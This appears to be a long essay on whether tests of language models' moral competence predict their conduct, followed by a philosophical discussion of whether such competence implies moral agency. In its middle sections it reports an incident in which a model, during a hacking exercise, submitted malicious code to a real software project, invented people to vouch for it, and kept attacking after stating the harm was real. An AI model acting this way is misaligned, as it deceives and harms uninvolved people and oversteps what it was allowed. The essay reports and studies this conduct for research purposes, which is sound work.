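Behavior on long tasks is hard to predict from short tests. If an agent commits a violation in one decision out of 1,000, a test with 100 questions has about a 90% chance of showing none. In a task with 500 decisions, the same agent has a 39% chance of at least one violation. Both figures assume a constant rate, which pressure would probably raise. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute, the subject matters beyond AI testing because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks without supervision.

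### Questionnaires and later behaviour

Jung and colleagues checked whether their questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations predicted how 16 of the models behaved in more ordinary tasks. For sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, then counted the gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users moving to large US cities, whose profiles were identical except for race. The researchers measured how much better off, socioeconomically, the neighbourhoods suggested to white users were than those suggested to Black users. For moral foundations, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice followed.

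None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. Correlations were weakly positive or negative, and some for sexism and racism were strongly negative, so the models with the least prejudiced answers sometimes behaved worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled letters for women with praise for qualities such as a "warm and generous spirit". One such letter does no harm, but a pattern of praising women for warmth and men for leadership would be a problem, because earlier research has linked these differences to hiring decisions.

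Sixteen models are too few to rule out a modest positive relationship. If the true correlation were 0.34, as in the studies of young offenders, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the strong negative correlations. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. Ajzen and Fishbein would also predict this mismatch, because agreeing with a statement about women and choosing adjectives for Kelly's reference are very different actions.

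The advice task is the most relevant to moral competence but also the least like conduct. It measures whether a model's advice matches the values the model endorsed, not whether the advice is good. A model that rated authority highly and told everyone to obey their boss would be consistent, but it would give a whistleblower bad advice.

Jung and colleagues cite four other studies from 2025 that found mismatches between what models say about themselves and what they do. Conduct is harder to predict from a questionnaire when an agent can gain by doing wrong, because the agent gives up nothing by answering correctly. The trading scenario that Libert and colleagues reworded offered such a temptation, but they compared one version of the scenario with another and did not compare a model's conduct with its own opinion of insider trading.

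### The AI Security Institute incident

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 accidentally allowed a direct comparison of a model's judgement with its conduct. AISI was testing how well several models could solve a hacking exercise in a simulated network, and had deliberately given them internet access and run them without some of the usual safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, did so in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic confirmed in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

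In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news site's summary of both organisations' findings, reports that Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first. When they failed, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose developers had no connection to the exercise, and invented people to vouch for it. A maintainer spotted and rejected the code, and the Institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. The model was still pressing the maintainers when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce.

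In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was deceiving as simulated. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the Institute as unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Two months later, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments designed to answer that question.

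The researchers restarted the run just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, with a simulator in place of the internet. In long tasks like this one, the software periodically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and had nothing to do with the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. In others they asked it about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

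With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in three of 25 runs.

The last result is worrying for a security team, but it also shows that the summary could influence the model's actions. The model stopped in 22 of 25 runs when the summary included an order to stop, but in none when it gave only the facts that made the order appropriate. This is almost the opposite of moral competence, which requires a system to respond to those facts.

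Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. This gap between answers and conduct depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real. All seven models consistently gave the right answer about harm, although their attack rates differed greatly. They would all get full marks on a test made up of such questions, so the test could not predict which of them would attack.

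### Motivation, context or belief

One explanation is that Mythos 5 mistakenly believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. Deceiving a simulated person in a hacking exercise is no worse than bluffing at poker. The model's reasoning supports this explanation, but its answers to direct questions count against it, because they changed with the evidence while its conduct did not. However, the question itself may have prompted the model to reconsider, and it may never have reached the same conclusion while working. Even then, the belief would be only a partial excuse, because the model should have checked whether the maintainer was real.

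A second explanation is that models attend to harm when a question raises it, but focus on the next technical step during a long technical task. In Rest's terms, this would be a failure of sensitivity. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Anthropic's replays also support this explanation. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people.

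Once the attack was under way, such edits hardly helped. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays from the middle or late stages, and in 5% when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum had built up. This would also explain why Järviniemi and colleagues saw no effect, since they added their evidence when the model was about to submit the code. But the edits differed in content as well as timing. The one that worked put a thought about harm into the model's own reasoning, while the others mainly supplied facts from which it could have inferred harm. Researchers could separate the effects of content and timing by inserting the same sentence at an early and a late point.

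The third explanation is that training favoured completing tasks, which biased the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file meant for AI coding assistants, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Weaker Claude models made these errors less often, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. All the invalid arguments also supported the conclusion that let the task continue.

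This one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated were easy to recognise, while bad arguments that the maintainer was real could have gone unnoticed. A better test would reverse the incentive by allowing the model to approach only real people. If its errors then favoured the conclusion that simulated people were real, it would be hard to deny that they were motivated. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about causes is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

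These explanations can all be partly true. A model might overlook the harm at first, then find reasons to dismiss it once most of the work is done, as people do. The evidence is weakest for an honest mistake that better information would have corrected. Under any of the three, though, Mythos 5's answers to direct questions were a poor guide to its conduct, even though the questions were about the same situation. Ajzen and Fishbein would expect answers to predict conduct best when the two correspond this closely.

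Models may behave better when they suspect a test, as they may on questionnaires. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5 and showed more awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the drop in attacks, while the Institute can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

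### How to test whether competence predicts conduct

Nobody had measured Mythos 5's moral competence before the incident, so the incident can't show whether a good test would have given a warning. To find out, a study would need to measure a model's competence first, and later its conduct in settings the test's writers had never seen.

In the first stage, researchers would test each model on new written cases, in the matched versions that Haas and colleagues recommend, and publish the scores with their predictions. Publishing first matters because a researcher who already knows which models misbehaved can nearly always find some part of a test that those models did badly on.

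In the second stage, a separate team would build simulated jobs, such as collecting overdue bills, screening tenants or managing a clinic's appointments. Each job would take hundreds of steps and have a goal that is hard to reach by permitted means. In some versions, the tempting shortcut would be acceptable, for example because the customer really had agreed to it. Without these versions, a model that refused everything would appear to be the best. The simulations should run without internet access, as the Institute has committed to doing for its own exercises until it has stronger controls.

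The researchers would also have to record how often the models suspected a test, and compare jobs that raised more suspicion with those that raised less. If competence were related to conduct only when the models were suspicious, the test would be predicting how well they behave when they think they are being examined.

#### Why general capability has to be controlled for

A model's general capability, meaning how good it is at tasks of all kinds, could affect both its competence score and its conduct. More capable models read long cases more accurately and write better analyses, so they will probably score higher. They may also make fewer careless mistakes when deployed. The scores would then correlate with good conduct even if they did not measure moral competence, just as shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

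The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely competence and conduct are related among models of equal capability:

$$r_{MB\cdot G} = \frac{r_{MB} - r_{MG}\,r_{BG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MG}^2)(1-r_{BG}^2)}}$$

Here $M$ is the moral competence score, $B$ is how well the model behaves and $G$ is its general capability. Suppose competence correlates 0.5 with good behaviour and 0.8 with capability, and capability correlates 0.6 with good behaviour. The partial correlation between $M$ and $B$, controlling for $G$, is then (0.5 − 0.48)/0.48, or about 0.04. The energy company would have learned almost nothing about the model's behaviour from the competence test that it had not already learned from a general benchmark.

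Capability can also hide a real relationship between a competence score and a model's behaviour, because some wrongs are difficult to commit. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for not going ahead |
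|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's attack rate is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for text, so its attack rate might have been higher in a longer test.

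A useful competence test could appear useless if capability makes wrongdoing easier. Suppose competence has no overall correlation with good behaviour, while capability correlates 0.8 with competence and −0.4 with good behaviour. The partial correlation between competence and good behaviour, controlling for capability, is then about 0.58. Among equally capable models, the more competent ones would behave much better, but a comparison of all models would not show this. The questionnaire results on racism may involve something similar. Within a model family, larger models tended to get better scores and give more unequal housing advice, perhaps because they knew more about both acceptable answers and neighbourhoods.

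The adjustment may remove too much, because understanding how a disconnection would affect a dialysis patient requires general intelligence but is also part of moral competence. This is a good reason to report the correlation both with and without the adjustment. The company choosing an agent mainly needs the unadjusted figure, because it doesn't care why one model treats customers better. Someone who claims to have measured moral competence also needs the adjusted figure, because otherwise the test might only be measuring reading comprehension.

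The best measure of capability is how well the agent does the same simulated jobs with the moral conflict removed. A general benchmark might be mostly mathematics, which has little to do with whether an agent can get past an obstacle in a billing system.

#### Finding enough models and enough violations

The study would need about 66 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.34. There are more models than that, but many are variants of one another. Researchers could learn more from a smaller number by comparing each model's scores on different skills. If one model is better than another at recognising deception but worse at recognising breaches of privacy, researchers would expect it to deceive customers less but leak their data more. A difference in general capability couldn't easily explain both results.

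Researchers could also test for causation by training a copy of an open model to judge written cases better, then measuring its conduct in simulated jobs. If its conduct improved along with its test scores, competence would probably be a cause of good conduct. If only the scores improved, the training probably just taught the model to do better on the test.

The competence score would also have to improve on simpler predictors, such as who developed the model, how often it refuses requests, and how it behaved in a previous simulated job. The last is likely to be a strong predictor. A competence test would be worth using if it predicted behaviour better in new kinds of job, where past behaviour is a less reliable guide.

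Even a successful study would not establish how often the rarest violations happen. To be 95% confident that an agent does something terrible less than once in 10,000 jobs, the company would need to observe about 30,000 jobs in which it never happens. Simulating that many jobs is possible for short ones but expensive for long ones. The company could start the agent on accounts where the company can reverse any mistake, keep a person in charge of disconnections, and compare the logs with the published predictions as the number of real jobs grows.

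## Would high competence be evidence of moral agency?

Suppose the energy company's agent does well on every part of such a study. A year later it disconnects a customer who had told it about her dialysis machine, and she ends up in intensive care. Her family hears about the test scores and might think that a system so good at moral judgement should have known better and deserves some of the blame. The company's lawyers might also like this idea, because it could shift some of the blame away from the company.

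Researchers who measure competence separately from agency can give an argument against the family's inference:

1. A system is morally competent if its outputs are appropriate because of the morally relevant considerations in a case.
2. This can be true of a system that doesn't own its acts, can't suffer from blame and has no experiences.
3. A moral agent has to own its acts, and may also need to be able to suffer from blame or have experiences.
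4. A system can therefore be morally competent without being a moral agent.

The argument for separating moral competence from moral agency faces two opposing objections. According to some theories of responsibility, people are responsible for their acts because they can use moral reasons, so a sufficiently competent system might be responsible for its acts too. Some philosophers hold instead that a system without feelings or commitments can only simulate responding to moral considerations. If they are right, present models may have no moral competence to measure.

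### Morality without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend a kind of moral agency that doesn't require a mind. They call a system an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. It is good if all its actions respect a chosen moral threshold, and evil if any of them violates it.

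The billing agent could easily qualify as a moral agent. It reacts to payments, sends reminders on its own initiative and learns which offers work. If the threshold rules out disconnecting people who depend on medical equipment, one such disconnection makes the agent evil. This verdict doesn't require the agent to have free will, mental states or responsibility, and Floridi and Sanders accept that their account greatly enlarges the class of moral agents.

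A competence score is no evidence of agency in Floridi and Sanders's sense, because a system can be an agent without any competence. A spam filter that learns from its users could qualify by deleting an email from a hospital, even if it can't tell which emails matter. Véliz (2021) objects in *Moral zombies* that a moral agent is by definition responsible for its moral actions. The disagreement is partly about what "moral agent" means, but the family's question is about blame, which Floridi and Sanders deliberately leave out.

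Functional morality, as Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen describe it in *Moral Machines* (2009), is closer to competence. They compare systems by how autonomous they are and how sensitive they are to ethical considerations. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy but little ethical sensitivity, while a program that teaches medical ethics may be sensitive but have little autonomy. A child safety lock reflects its designers' values but can't assess anything, so its morality is only operational. A system with functional morality can itself assess and respond to moral challenges. Wallach and Allen treat full moral agency as a further level, so a high score could support a claim of functional morality without settling who is to blame.

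### Does using moral reasons make someone responsible?

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace starts with the person doing the blaming and asks when it would be fair to hold someone responsible (quoted in *Feeling Good*, a review of the book in First Things). He answers that the person being blamed needs powers of reflective self-control, meaning the ability to grasp and apply moral reasons and to govern their conduct by them. It would be unfair to blame a toddler for breaking a promise, because she doesn't yet understand what a promise is.

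Susan Wolf reaches a similar view in *Freedom within Reason* (1990). She thinks responsible people are those who can do the right thing for the right reasons. In an earlier article she imagined JoJo, a sadistic dictator's son who grows up to share his father's values. JoJo does exactly what he wants and approves of his own desires, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing has left him without the ability to tell right from wrong, which is very close to moral competence.

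Someone could turn these theories into an argument that competence brings agency with it:

1. Anyone who can grasp moral reasons and govern their conduct by them is responsible for what they do.
2. A model with high analytical and practical competence can do both.
3. Such a model is therefore responsible for what it does, and so is a moral agent.

The main question is whether these abilities are enough for responsibility in any being, or only in beings otherwise like us. Wallace and Wolf wanted to distinguish responsible adults from children and from people with serious mental disorders. All these people have feelings and mind being blamed. Fairness matters to Wallace because blame can do harm, but if nothing can harm a model, blaming it may be pointless rather than fair or unfair. Véliz similarly argues that locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, because only a being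 that values freedom can lose anything by being locked up.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that an agent can deserve praise even if praising it does no good. An agent that helps a stranger because helping is right deserves credit, whether or not the credit makes it happy. This separates what an agent deserves from how others should treat it. Someone who thinks deserving blame just means deserving to suffer will not accept the reply.

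The claim that a competent model can govern its conduct by moral reasons also needs evidence, and a written test can show only that the model grasps those reasons. In the replays of the AISI incident, Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack even when it could say that the attack would harm a real person. This doesn't prove that it was unable to stop. A man who loses his temper could usually have kept it, and Wallace's account requires only the general ability to govern one's conduct by moral reasons. But evidence of that ability has to come from occasions when a moral reason changed what the model did. There is a little such evidence for Mythos 5, which attacked far less often when Anthropic inserted a thought about harm early in the task.

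Dai sees control as the main obstacle. She uses three conditions for responsibility from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit: an agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai accepts that AI systems may be able to represent complex moral judgements, but doubts that they have the relevant control over many of the harms people worry about. For example, the billing agent might correctly judge that a confused customer needs a visit from a social worker, but only be able to offer a payment plan, charge a late fee or disconnect the customer.

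#### A functionalist case for agency in present models

In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) argues that language models already have some degree of moral agency. The argument relies on compatibilism, the view that an act can be free even if earlier events determined it, as long as it comes from the agent's own reasons and values. Porter set a model's temperature to zero, gave it moral dilemmas, added complications such as personal relationships and social pressure, and asked it to reconsider. The model adjusted its choices in response to new information and inconsistencies in its own answers, which Porter counts as evidence of compatibilist free will.

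Porter's argument is weakest where it treats adjusting an answer as responding to a reason. Social pressure is often a bad reason to change a moral verdict, and a model that gave in to whoever spoke last would adjust its answers readily. Porter's hypothesis would have failed only if the decisions had stayed the same, but sometimes they should stay the same. The matched cases that Haas and colleagues recommend would be a better test because they also include changes that should not affect the answer. Passing that test would support Porter's claim about reasons, but not the further claim that responding to reasons is enough for agency.

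### Moral zombies

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. Suppose it is standing on your foot and you tell it that this hurts. It steps off, as anyone would. But it has never felt pain, and Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave. Algorithms resemble zombies in some of what they do, and she argues that they can't be moral agents either:

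1. To be a moral agent, one must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel can value things or understand what it means to hurt someone.
4. Algorithms can't feel, so they can't be moral agents.

Véliz argues that there isn't enough evidence to think algorithms have feelings, but doesn't claim to have proved that they have none. Most experts agree about present systems. Freire and colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, but a 70% chance that one will exist by 2100.

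The claim that values and moral understanding need feelings is more disputed, and Semler rejects it. People can understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of what an octopus's pain is like, and someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally. Véliz answers that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain, but that a moral agent must have felt some. Semler then asks what this minimal experience adds if a zombie could know that pain is bad, explain why it was wrong to hurt someone and offer compensation. She admits that her claim is partly speculative, because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. It's hard to see how a test score could resolve the dispute, since both philosophers are discussing a zombie that would get a perfect score.

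Véliz also makes the testable claim that no system without sentience will be able to identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. In her view, an algorithm can only pursue proxies for what matters, such as not making people cry. It will go wrong when a nurse has to vaccinate a child, and if a programmer adds an exception for vaccination, it will go wrong somewhere else. She is predicting failure in unfamiliar cases, so she would be wrong if a model without feelings handled them as well as thoughtful people do. To defend her claim against such a result, a supporter would have to say that the test had missed something or that the model had feelings after all.

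Language models have already made one part of Véliz's argument look dated. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. Lazar reports that while he was researching requests for help evading unjust rules, Claude was reluctant to assist him but explained why, and was reassured when he addressed its concerns. Véliz could reply that this only looks like persuasion, but we can no longer tell the difference from the system's behavior.

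Her position draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act morally without feelings. Lazar asks whether a competent model without feelings would refute theories like Hume's. He also says a model's moral judgements might depend on circuits that work like emotions, which could support those theories. Researchers would therefore need to know how a model reached its answers, as well as how good they were.

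### Sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that models lack commitments rather than feelings. His argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has the free will that matters for responsibility.
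4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.

He concludes that they are not suitable subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. When a thermometer reads 22°C, people take the number to be about the temperature, but it has no meaning for the thermometer. If the number is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned. A woman who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, because the thought has a meaning for her. Keshet calls her kind of intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Making a promise requires intrinsic intentionality, because the person making it has to understand that she is the one who must keep it.

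Keshet's argument depends much more on its fourth premise than on sampling, despite what the title suggests. That premise is that a model's words mean nothing to it and that it can't treat its outputs as its own. Keshet is right that picking tokens at random doesn't amount to choosing, but Porter, who removed the randomness altogether, could agree, and Keshet himself accepts that free will doesn't depend on randomness.

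Keshet defends this premise on the grounds that models learn statistical patterns in text, and he thinks their outputs come from these patterns rather than from reasons. He also writes that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of next-token prediction, but in later stages developers often train a model on answers it has sampled itself. In any case, how a model was trained doesn't settle what it has learned. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment with a model that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers changed this representation, its moves changed too. Freire and colleagues caution that such results don't establish understanding in the human sense. But the results do show that learning to predict a sequence can produce more than a record of which symbols tend to follow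 which.

Keshet also points out that a model may say that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two. Researchers could test this by showing a model both answers and checking whether it revises one of them and applies the revision consistently in new cases. A model that passed would no longer be an example of this problem, but that probably wouldn't change Keshet's mind, because he holds that equivalent behaviour doesn't establish that a system's states mean anything to it. He leaves open whether intrinsic intentionality has a physical basis. Without an account of that basis, it is difficult to say what evidence could show that a future model had intrinsic intentionality.

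Keshet and Véliz could accept that a model's answers change with the relevant facts and still deny that the model responds to those facts as reasons. Competence, as Haas and colleagues use the term, doesn't require the facts to matter to the system. The case for measuring competence separately therefore still holds against both arguments, as long as nobody takes the measure to cover more than competence in this sense.

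### What a score could change

Lazar expects any plausible theory of personhood to require some kind of normative competence. He uses "person" to mean someone who has rights against others and can be wronged. Having interests that count is not enough, since shrimp might have such interests but are not persons. He also considers whether competence and rational autonomy, roughly the ability to work out what one wants from life and pursue it, would together be enough for personhood. If so, developers would have to decide whether they may withhold autonomy from a system that could have it.

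Meeting a necessary condition for personhood is usually weak evidence of it. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 2% chance of being a person and a 50% chance of passing a test that they are sure any person would pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is a person rises to 0.02/0.5, or 4%. If they had given it a 95% chance of passing, the chance that it is a person would rise to only 2.1%. A pass is therefore weaker evidence when models are more likely to pass. A clear failure would rule out personhood, but only if nothing else, such as a trained habit of refusing, could have caused it.

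| View | What a high score would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | The system's acts stay within a moral threshold | Whether it is an agent, which depends on how it works |
| Wallace and Wolf | The model can grasp moral reasons and, if the test covers conduct, act on them | Whether that is enough in a being so unlike us |
| Semler | It has moral concepts, responds to moral reasons and understands them | Whether it acts on beliefs, desires and intentions |
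| Véliz | Proxies for moral reasons work better than she expected | Whether it feels or values anything |
| Keshet | Its outputs meet moral standards | Whether it is committed to any of them |
| Lazar, on personhood | It meets one necessary condition | Whether it meets the others |

A score could matter most on Semler's view, because the abilities she considers necessary for moral agency overlap heavily with what a good competence test would measure. The list she uses for moral understanding includes following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving one in one's own words, and applying it to a similar case, all of which a researcher could test. Semler doesn't think simple chatbots are moral agents, and she expects artificial moral agents to be difficult to develop.

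### Does the word "competence" mislead?

In everyday English, a competent adult can make her own decisions and answer for them, and a court may have to decide whether a defendant is competent to stand trial. A reader told that a model is morally competent could easily infer that it is fit to be blamed. Véliz calls words that bring in human concepts unnoticed "linguistic Trojan horses", a phrase borrowed from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey.

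Freire and colleagues cite research in which describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affected how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. They also describe a study in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, but people who thought it was conscious were not. The word "competence" might therefore make people rely on a model more, even if it didn't make them think of it as an agent. Researchers could check by describing the same test results to people in different words, then asking who was to blame for the disconnection.

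| Wording | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | Separates good answers from what produced them | Sounds like fitness to take the blame |
| Functional morality | Leaves open whether the system has a mind | Unfamiliar, and covers fairly crude systems |
| Moral factor | Implies no agency | Could also describe a speed bump |
| Agentic tool | Reminds readers that people set the system's goals | Tells them nothing about its moral judgement |
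| "Its decisions followed the relevant facts in 92 of 100 matched cases" | States what the researchers observed | Too long for regular use |

Brey's (2014) term "moral factor" covers any part of a social or technical network that has moral implications, and is an alternative to calling artefacts moral agents. Freire and colleagues use "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence but whose goals and limits still depend on people. Both terms avoid exaggeration by omitting what competence tests are supposed to measure. "Moral competence" is probably still the best short name as long as researchers define it and report what they observed, although companies that advertise a "morally competent" agent are unlikely to include the definition.

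### Who answers for the disconnection?

The customer's family can settle most of their complaint without deciding whether the agent is a moral agent. The energy company chose the agent, gave it the power to disconnect people and decided how closely to supervise it. Keshet places responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Véliz worries that if people blame algorithms, those who build and use them will escape blame and become reckless. Her worry is a good reason to be careful about calling a model a moral agent, but it isn't evidence that no model could be one, since a belief can be true even if companies would abuse it.

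Even if the AI were a moral agent, its blame wouldn't necessarily reduce anyone else's. If a human employee had cut off the customer, the family could blame him and still hold the company responsible for giving him a target of 200 accounts and no training.

The score does affect how much the people involved are to blame. A company that ignored a low score, or never tested the agent, was more careless than one that tested it thoroughly and kept a person in charge of disconnections. A high score might show that the company had good reason to expect sound decisions, but it would not show that the company was right to let the agent make this one alone.

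An agent may do something nobody foresaw even when everyone has taken reasonable care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that technology complicates decisions about responsibility because it affects what people decide and how they decide it. But society can settle who pays without finding someone who deserves blame. The law can make dog owners pay for damage their dogs do, even if the owners were careful. It could likewise make an energy company pay for its agent's mistakes, whatever the agent's moral competence score.
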